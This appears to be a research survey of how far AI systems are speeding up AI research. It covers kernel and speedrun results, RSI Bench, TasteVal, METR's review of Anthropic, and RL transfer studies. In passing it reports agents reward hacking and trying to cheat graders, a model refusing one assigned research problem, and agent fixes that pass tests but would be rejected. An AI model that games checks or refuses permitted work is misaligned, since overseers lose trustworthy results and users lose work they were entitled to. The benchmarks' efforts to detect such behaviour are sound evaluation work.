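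AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing up large matrices in a kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The kernel multiplies the matrices block by block, and the new rule made it 23% faster. Google DeepMind reported that this reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The overall saving is so much smaller because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. Suppose a training run takes 100 days, and one operation takes up 5 of them. Cutting that operation's time by 23% saves 1.15 days, so the run now takes 98.85 days. In the original 100 days, the laboratory could do 1.012 times as much training:

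multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time × reduction) = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.05 × 0.23) ≈ 1.012

If "23%" means the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time falls by 19% and the saving is 0.9%, still about 1%. This gain is in physical compute, but it raises effective compute by the same factor.

On a training run that costs $500 million, saving 1% is worth $5 million, far more than the search is likely to cost. But the saving contributes little to progress. The training compute of the largest models is estimated to grow fivefold a year, which equals about 140 improvements of this size. Even if the operation took no time, the multiplier would be only 1.05. To get a large gain from kernels, a laboratory has to speed up most of the operations in training. Cutting the time they all take by 23% would give a multiplier of 1.30.

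Recursive's results suggest that agents can improve many kernels at once. SOL-ExecBench contains 235 kernel-writing tasks from real workloads, scored on a scale where 0.5 means well-optimised code in PyTorch, a standard software library, and 1.0 means the estimated limit of the hardware. Recursive's post *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports an average score of 0.754, up from a previous best of 0.699, which closes 18% of the remaining gap to 1.0. The system led in all four categories, by 0.015 to 0.087. According to Socher's talk, it found its kernels in a couple of days. The average gives every kernel equal weight, however much of a training run it takes up, so it cannot be converted into a saving in training time.

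### Training recipes and optimisers

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible on eight H100s. In 83 record-setting contributions, people cut the time from 45 minutes to 79.7 seconds, an average of about 4% per record. Recursive reports that its system reached 77.5 seconds, a further 2.8% reduction. The company's code repository gives 77.3 seconds on rented machines, with official timing still pending at the time of Socher's talk. The gain is similar to or larger than those of recent human entries, so on this task the system performs about as well as a successful contestant, though it had the advantage of starting from everything earlier contestants had found.

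Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a narrower search, in which coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic could change only the optimiser, the training schedule, the initial weights and some settings. In two weeks the agents made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours of Nvidia H200 chip time. They cut the training steps needed to reach the target from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. This version of the contest counts steps rather than seconds, so an optimiser is not penalised for making each step slower.

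At $2.50 per chip-hour, the search would have cost about $35,000 for a 2% saving. It would pay for itself on any training run that costs more than $1.75 million, if the saving held at that scale. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs of up to eight days with 18 models, expresses no strong conviction that methods from this kind of speedrun will scale or that developers would use them in real training. Karpathy's 20 changes are more encouraging, since the agent found them in runs of a few minutes and they still worked in a run of about two hours. But frontier training runs last weeks or months on thousands of chips.

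Agents have found larger gains in post-training, where people have spent less time refining the standard methods. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, evolutionary search found a method that scored 69.4% on a post-training task, compared with 48.0% for Group Relative Policy Optimization. This baseline is an RL algorithm that learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem.

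Such a gain is less impressive if the baseline left more room for improvement. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, instead tested whether agents could match a strong human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models had never seen the paper that introduced it. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Agents therefore seem better at improving on an ordinary baseline than at inventing a method that rivals the best recent human ones, though these early results cover only one such method.

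### A new architecture in five minutes

The clearest architectural improvement that an AI system found in 2026 came from Recursive's work on NanoChat, the small language model that Karpathy's agent had also tried to improve. The task is to get the lowest error from about five minutes of training. Recursive's system reached 0.9109 bits per byte, compared with the community's best of 0.9372, and matched the community's best 1.3 times as fast.

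One of the changes gave the network lookup tables for pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens. When the text contains "New York", for example, a simple formula turns the pair into a row number in a table, and the network retrieves the list of numbers in that row. It adds them to the values that attention passes between tokens, and a gate controls how much they count. Training adjusts both the tables and the gate. The model can then use information about common word combinations without spending time on extra attention layers, which is valuable when training lasts only five minutes.

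Recursive tested the result with ten random seeds, so it is unlikely to be luck. It also removed reward hacks from the community's program before comparing the two. The lookup tables account for only part of the speed-up, because the system also widened the network, enlarged the batches, changed the optimiser's momentum and used a newer attention kernel. Recursive connects the tables to existing techniques, so the system may have adapted a known idea rather than invented one.

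All this evidence comes from tiny models and very short runs. A large model trains on "New York" so often that it might learn the pair just as well without a table, which would shrink the advantage. But the tables might free part of a large network for harder tasks. Only larger tests could settle this, and they cost far more than the search that found the idea.

### RSI Bench

These contests and tasks each test a narrow part of AI research, and many of their best results are improvements on a single program. RSI Bench, which Scale AI published in December 2026, covers much more of the field. About 60 AI researchers contributed its 45 tasks, which include choosing training data, designing architectures and making models cheaper to run.

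In each task the agent gets code, data, a working baseline and up to 12 H100-hours. It can check its work with a validation script any number of times. Yi and Gosai then copy only the submission into a clean environment and use a hidden test to measure how much the agent has improved on the baseline. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 percentage points between the baseline and a perfect result, so it scores 71%. An attempt that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score, down to −100%, and an invalid one gets zero. Each model makes three attempts at every task. Before adding a task, Yi and Gosai have agents try to cheat its grader, and they fix any exploit that works.

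GPT-6.2 Astra led the 13 models tested with 29.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4%, and GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%. Agents made real progress on infrastructure and post-training, but the best average on pretraining tasks was only 6.2%. Part of the reason may be that pretraining tests are noisy and need a lot of compute, since 12 hours of chip time allow only a few serious experiments. Yi and Gosai also blame the agents for stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and looking for shortcuts.

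A discovery can be useful even if it closes only a small percentage of the gap to a perfect score. Recursive's NanoChat improvement closes 2.8% of the gap to zero bits per byte (0.0263 ÷ 0.9372), but it makes training 1.3 times as fast.

The curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the transformer shows how large the difference can be. In that curve, 1.9 of the error is impossible to remove, so a perfect model would score only 42% against a baseline with an error of 3.28. Reducing the error from 3.28 to 3.08 would score 6.1%, about the same as the best average on RSI Bench's pretraining tasks. To achieve the same reduction with the old method, a developer would need this much more compute:

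((3.28 − 1.9) ÷ (3.08 − 1.9))^(1 ÷ 0.093) ≈ 5.4 times

The exact factor means little here because the curve comes from tiny models trained on different text. The calculation also doesn't show that the agents' discoveries were worth nearly this much. An average of 6.2% could come from one good result among several failures, and some pretraining tasks may not use prediction error as their score. But the percentage alone doesn't show that an improvement was small, or how well a human researcher would have done with the same 12 hours.

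### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI has its own index of this kind, which covers debugging research systems, optimising kernels and training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on it in July 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%, according to *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), an introduction to recursive self-improvement on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The 16-point rise shows progress on OpenAI's chosen tasks, but 57.9% is not a pass rate and cannot be meaningfully compared with the 29.7% on RSI Bench.

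OpenAI also assigns its models to risk levels for self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, the first of its publicly released models to reach that level. According to the definition quoted in the forecasting question *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, a model reaches High when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Such an assistant could run the loop well but still need someone else to decide what is worth investigating.

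### TasteVal

Choosing the next experiment is part of deciding what to investigate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from coding. It gave models eight research problems on subjects such as selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning and making models resist adversarial prompts. The real problems are secret, but in a published example the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose the 500 million that will best train a small model.

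The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The model then proposes the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

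They then compared how much experiment compute each researcher needed to reach the same score. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score the best expert ends with after 40, the model's efficiency is 2. If the model takes 40 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 10, its efficiency is 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn call this ratio a compute multiplier, but it measures how well a researcher uses experiments, not how efficient a training method is.

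Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results on individual problems often differed by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn left that problem out for everyone, its result fell slightly to 2.25. A run cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the chip, while a human attempt cost $9,123 including salary.

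The models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Part of the difference may arise because progress slows during a run. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of the final improvement in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that does about 5% better than the expert throughout will match the expert's final score after 20 hours, so a 5% better result counts as a twofold gain in efficiency. The efficiency trend is therefore a better measure of how quickly models find improvements that humans could also reach than of how far they can go beyond them.

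### How both results can hold

On RSI Bench, the best model closes less than a third of the gap between the baseline and perfection, while on TasteVal, the best model outperforms experts. Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring against different standards. Suppose the baseline in a pretraining task has an error of 3.00 and the best expert reduces it to 2.90 in 40 hours. A model that reaches 2.90 in 17.4 hours is 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, but on RSI Bench's scale, where perfection means zero error, both have closed only 3.3% of the gap.

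The conditions also differ. An attempt at RSI Bench ends when the agent decides to stop, whereas a model in TasteVal continues until one of its budgets runs out. Stopping too early was a common failure in RSI Bench. TasteVal also allows more than three times as much chip time and has a separate coding agent handle the implementation. The separate agent may not matter much, since Opus 4.8's efficiency was 0.84 with it and 0.80 when Jaffe and Sherburn had the model do the implementation itself.

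TasteVal also sets an unusually clear goal, because its scoring function is fast and reliable. Researchers in a laboratory often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems the drop could be chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the scoring function. But a drop is what one would expect if part of the models' success came from having a number to optimise.

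Models were also worse than the best experts at recognising noise. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, while the experts usually made one change at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea halfway through.

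### Thinking instead of testing

Better judgement could partly make up for a shortage of chips, which matters for the research account's premise that limited compute for experiments does not block the process. On tasks like TasteVal's, doubling a researcher's efficiency has the same effect as running experiments on chips that are twice as fast. Doubling the number of chips has a different effect, because a larger cluster runs more experiments at once but does not let the researcher learn from more rounds of results.

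One way to improve judgement is to think for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. The model began to predict numerical results, set conditions for abandoning an experiment and read more of the literature. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no gain.

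A model that could predict the results of experiments perfectly would not need to run them. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 completed experiments, with the earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict the scores. The simplest guess is that each score will match the previous experiment's. Current models eliminate half of that guess's avoidable error, which is the part not caused by randomness. Extrapolating the trend, Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that models will eliminate 90% of it by October 2030. Even then, the predictions would be about experiments on small models, and laboratories' most expensive experiments are on large ones.

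### How original the ideas are

Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most of the less efficient runs ended with a known recipe with adjusted settings. The more efficient runs usually combined several published components, and some changed a component's structure. None of the 540 submissions contained a structural component new to the literature, and a further search through about 1,600 experiments from the best runs found none.

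By this standard, the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were adjusted recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% changed a component. So on problems that allow 40 hours of chip time, a researcher can match or beat experts by choosing well among known ideas. This supports the argument that undiscovered combinations are worth searching for, but it doesn't show whether agents could find something as different from its predecessors as the transformer was.

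TasteVal also gives every researcher the problem to solve, whereas a laboratory has to choose its own. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that choice. Zhong, Xu and colleagues had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the human communities in broad direction but fell far behind in specific approaches. The comparison partly measures agreement with human researchers, since a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would count against the model that proposed it.

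## How much AI has sped up research inside the laboratories

An agent that is better than experts at choosing experiments may still add little to a laboratory's progress, which also depends on hiring, chips and decisions about what to pursue. The fullest public evidence on the overall effect comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its records in 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent just over eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR never asked to try the unreleased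 models, so it relied entirely on records and interviews.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if a program or a language model can grade the result. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

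### How METR compared the rates

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI includes models that Anthropic never released, dated from the day most employees could use them. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025.

The choice of dividing line can greatly change the measured acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes an earlier comparison by Anthropic, made when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. Growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast, when the line was placed at Claude Opus 4.5. It rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3 times as fast, when the line was placed at the next model, Opus 4.6. The period after Opus 4.6 was only two months long and ended with an unusually large jump.

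By October METR had a year of data after the dividing line.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from changing the assumption about how difficult a benchmark's tasks are. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

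This assumption matters most when models are close to a perfect score. With the slope of 0.21 that Epoch gives ARC-AGI, its formula counts a rise from 50% to 70% as 4.0 points of capability and a rise from 95% to 97.5% as 3.4. The last few tasks count for so much because the formula assumes they are far harder than the rest. If difficulty were spread evenly over 20 points, the first rise would still count as 4 points, but the second would count as only 0.5. Models are getting closer to perfect scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, so estimates of the company's recent progress depend more on this assumption than estimates of its earlier progress do.

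METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case including them distorts the comparison and 1.9 may be closer to the truth.

### A jump or a faster trend

The released models alone are weaker evidence of a speedup. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at them could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A single jump can look like a faster rate at first. If a laboratory normally gains 15 points a year and gets a one-time bonus of 8 in the first year, it gains 23 points that year, about 1.5 times its old pace. After two years it has gained 38 points, and the apparent pace has fallen to about 1.3 times the old one.

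Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A one-time jump should have lowered it, so the increase is good evidence of a lasting change, but this evidence depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

The gains may also be smaller on real work than on benchmarks. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers found in March 2026 that maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A constant gap would make every model look more useful than it is but would not affect the rate of improvement. METR's estimate is too high for real work only if the gap has widened since October 2025, for example because developers now train more heavily on tasks that resemble the tests.

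### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would make it 1.8 times as fast if the causes add, or about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8) if they multiply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also take a figure of about 1.7 from METR's estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

The 80% is a subjective judgement, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. METR is confident that the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, did not cause the acceleration. Other explanations remain, such as hiring, which one researcher told METR was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR thinks that other factors had a large role in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, and that AI became the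 main cause later.

Progress sped up by about this much once before, when AI systems did very little research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and RL. A doubling of the pace is therefore weak evidence of automated research unless other evidence links it to AI.

In the interviews, a researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them. METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

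### What Anthropic redacted

The published assessment omits much of the case for crediting AI. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the redactions also cover METR's reasons for believing that AI is now the main cause.

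Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

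It therefore matters how far that judgement can be trusted. METR kept control of its conclusions, but it acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. The result does not look like wishful thinking, because METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

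METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

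In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated how much AI had sped up research.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when AI is a plausible cause and progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra believes that it already has. We can't tell from the AECI which of them is right, because reasonable analyses of it give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

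### The laboratories' own measures

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures about their use of AI, but most of these describe activity rather than progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how companies allocate compute. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026.

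If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no other help, the remaining work would take 74% of the original time, and research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger because Claude also helps with work people lead, or smaller if the work Claude leads is less important or still takes a long time.

Anthropic's figures for code are higher. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's production systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a popular post that mistook this for a share of the engineers. Anthropic also reported that each contributor now adds eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make the company's researchers more than twice as productive. The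 productivity gain can be much smaller than eightfold because people now use code for jobs that were not worth doing when it took more effort to write.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

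OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents spend as much as $23,000 a day on them, according to Udinmwen. Over 250 working days, that would come to $5.75 million for one person. Spending on this scale suggests that OpenAI finds the agents valuable, but it does not show how much research the company gets in return. The agents' success varies widely by task. They complete 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

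### Why staff reports mislead

The largest figure comes from informal Slack polls in October, in which Anthropic employees estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Researchers can accurately report how much faster AI makes a task and still overstate how much it speeds up their research. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to build a chart of past experiments in one hour instead of the 12 it would have taken by hand. The researcher is 12 times as fast at that task. But if the chart was worth only two hours of work, the researcher would not have built it without AI, and the real gain is closer to a factor of 2. Writing code faster also does not shorten a large training run.

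In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR said the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The survey supported the view that AI was helping less, so flawed self-reports do not always exaggerate AI's contribution.

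Researchers also disagree about how to convert a gain for individual staff into faster progress for the company. Anthropic reported that Mythos made its employees four times as productive, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that speeding up everything the researchers do fivefold would be enough. Cotra infers from METR's results that researchers now work perhaps ten times as fast, which falls between the two. Because these conversions differ so much, the 12-fold reports can't be used to confirm or contradict METR's estimate of 2.

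### Environments or algorithms

METR's 80% covers AI used anywhere in R&D, whether to speed up a kernel or to turn old bugs into practice tasks. Bot Mutiny notes that METR gives no figures for individual stages of training. Anthropic's 26% also covers AI R&D as a whole, and the success rates that Udinmwen reports are for jobs, such as checking training runs, that could be part of either environment building or work on algorithms and kernels. None of these figures separates the two, so they don't show which one produced the speed-up.

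A second OpenAI post from November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), examines how the company's researchers divide their time. This is more relevant to the question, but time spent on an activity doesn't show how much capability it added. A thousand hours of work on environments might add either less capability than one good idea for an optimiser or far more.

Anthropic may have the necessary evidence. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes metrics on pretraining and RL and the training compute used in each domain. Publishing a breakdown by stage would help but would not be enough, because faster gains from RL could come from better environments or a better algorithm, and faster gains from pretraining could come from better text or a better optimiser. To separate these causes, Anthropic would need something like the four-run comparison described earlier.

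The estimates limit how much recent progress either account can explain. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, it would have made half of its current progress anyway. If AI supplies 80% of the rest, it accounts for 40% of the total, plus whatever it was already contributing before October 2025. Even if all of that 40% came from better algorithms, the research account would explain most of the speed-up but not most of the progress.

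The progress METR measured was on well-specified tasks, and it fits both the environment account and the research account. Such tasks are the easiest to turn into training environments, and they are equally convenient for testing a new optimiser or architecture.

METR's findings on bottlenecks fit the environment account less well, since it holds that the supply of good environments is the main limit on progress. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. Environments may never have been the main limit there, or AI may have removed the shortage by building enough of them, as the account predicts. Anthropic redacted the details that might show which explanation is right.

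## Controlled tests of whether reasoning transfers between environments

A laboratory changes its data, methods and chips at the same time, so researchers can't tell from its records what its model learned from any one environment. They can investigate this by training copies of a small open model on different tasks, then testing every copy on tasks that none of them practised. The results bear on the environment account's last premise, that practice either transfers widely or covers so many tasks that it doesn't have to.

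### Four kinds of transfer

Suppose a model has practised only the shortest-route puzzle described earlier, on maps with six towns. Its skill could carry over in four ways.

| Kind of transfer | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| New instances of the same environment | A six-town map the model has not seen |
| New environments in the same domain | A different puzzle about networks, such as visiting every town exactly once |
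| New domains | A chemistry question or a programming task |
| Longer tasks | A map with 60 towns, or a delivery plan that needs several shortest routes |

The more widely a skill transfers, the fewer environments developers need to build. Developers would also like models to learn weeks-long work from shorter tasks, because RL needs many attempts at each task, which makes practicing on the long ones very expensive.

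### What a clean test requires

The test has to use environments from families that the model never trained on. If one program generates both the training and test problems, a high score shows only the first kind of transfer.

The model must also not have seen the test answers during training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found problems on which a weak model matched the stored answer more often than a strong model did. Many of those stored answers were wrong, and the researchers suspect that the weak model had memorised them during pretraining. Generating new problems for the test avoids this.

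Third, the test needs a control model that gets the same amount of training on other material, because the model being tested might have improved just as much from more of its earlier training.

Finally, researchers need to know what the model could already do before training. They measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

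pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% but makes the model stop using the approach that occasionally solved the second problem. The average success rate on a single attempt then rises, while the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts falls.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.5% | 96% |
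| After training | 45% | 50% |

Some apparent gains have little to do with reasoning, because an untrained model may solve a problem but write the answer in a form that the grader rejects. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) separates gains in formatting from gains in reasoning by using a strict score and a lenient one that ignores formatting. In short RL runs, the model mostly learned the format, though 2,000 further training steps also raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%.

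Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite experiments in which Alibaba's Qwen models improved substantially at mathematics when trained with random or wrong rewards, but other model families improved much less. A gain in mathematics after training on something else is therefore weak evidence of transfer if researchers have seen it only in Qwen models.

### More environments or more problems

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on more environments makes models more accurate on environments they have not seen. They wrote 400 environments, including sorting, Sudoku and integration, each a program that can generate an unlimited number of problems. They set aside 50 at random, then trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others, with the same training set-up each time. All four models were more accurate on the 50 unseen environments when they had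 trained on more environments.

Each environment started with its easiest problems and moved up a level whenever the model got 90% right at the current level. After 400 steps, the models had reached level 12 in some environments and were still at level 0 in others. Training on a fixed range of levels from 0 to 20 gave worse results, even though it covered every level the models had reached.

The 50 test environments came from the same team as the others and also consist of short text problems that a program can check, so accuracy on them measures transfer between fairly similar environments. Zeng and colleagues also used six public benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. They started from a model with 1.5 billion weights that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 chip-hours of RL. Training it in all 400 environments for about 1,100 chip-hours raised its average benchmark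 score by 3.37 points, while 3,600 more chip-hours on its old problems raised it by 0.49.

That control is stricter than an equal-compute comparison because training on the old problems used over three times as much compute. But the new environments differed from the old problems in subject and adjustable difficulty as well as number, so the 3.37 points can't be attributed to variety alone.

Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with Agent World Model's generated environments. Both experiments used far fewer environments than laboratories could afford. Li and colleagues write that researchers have yet to establish scaling laws for environments, so the value of going from 10,000 environments to 100,000 is unknown.

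Zeng and colleagues wrote their environments by hand. They had tried using leading models to write them but found it hard to keep the problems clear and the graders reliable. Their result supports the environment account's claim that variety is valuable, but not its claim that models can supply it cheaply. EvoEnv and Agent World Model later provided better evidence for the second claim.

### AutoEnv

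*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used coding agents to build environments with deliberately different rules, at an average cost of $4.12 each. Of 100 themes, 65 produced working environments, and the researchers kept 36 of these for testing. Seven models earned between 12% and 49% of the estimated maximum reward. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 49%, and GPT-5 scored 47%. These models are more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

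Zhang and colleagues then compared ways for an agent to improve with experience. Most of these methods rewrite the agent's prompt or code and leave the model's weights unchanged. The agent practised in each environment and was scored on new levels of that environment. The experiment therefore tests whether one way of learning works in many environments, but not whether a skill learned in one environment helps in another.

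On six environments, the best of eight methods raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 35.0% to 43.0%. On all 36, the best of four methods raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average only from 39.4% to 42.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no fixed method works well across such varied environments. However, the two tests also differed in the model used and the number of methods tried. Picking the best method for each environment would have raised Gemini's average to 47.8%, but part of that gain comes from choosing after seeing the scores.

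A smaller experiment in the same study is more informative about transfer. Zhang and colleagues kept the rules of some environments but reversed the meanings of the words, so that poison might restore health and water might reduce it. Performance fell by 68.8%. The change would not have affected an agent that had learned only from the consequences of its actions, so the models must have relied heavily on the words' usual meanings. Relying on those meanings helps in a new environment that resembles the ordinary world, but leads to mistakes when the environment is different.

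### From mathematics to other subjects

Mathematics is a popular training subject because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned through RL, with a reward for the right final answer. Another learned through supervised fine-tuning to imitate correct worked solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. The table gives averages over four tests of each type.

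| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The two methods improved the model's mathematics by about the same amount, but imitation made it much worse at other tasks. Its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after imitation, but was 70.0 after RL.

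The gains in other reasoning are less impressive than they look. About two thirds of RL's gain came from one planning test, on which the untrained model scored 10.7 and both trained copies scored over 65. The untrained model may have scored so low because it often failed to answer in the expected form. On the other three tests, which cover science, programming and medicine, RL on mathematics still raised the average score from 36.6 to 46.2, while imitation raised it only to 37.5.

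Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. RL reinforces solutions the model wrote itself, so most of its word choices stay nearly the same. Imitation trains it to reproduce another model's text word for word, including habits unrelated to the answer. Measurements of the two copies' token probabilities are consistent with this explanation. An audit of more than 20 released models also found better transfer after RL, though those models differed in many other ways.

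The same problems can therefore help or harm a model's general ability, depending on the training method. This affects estimates of how useful environments are, because several of the pipelines described earlier use them partly to collect solutions for models to imitate.

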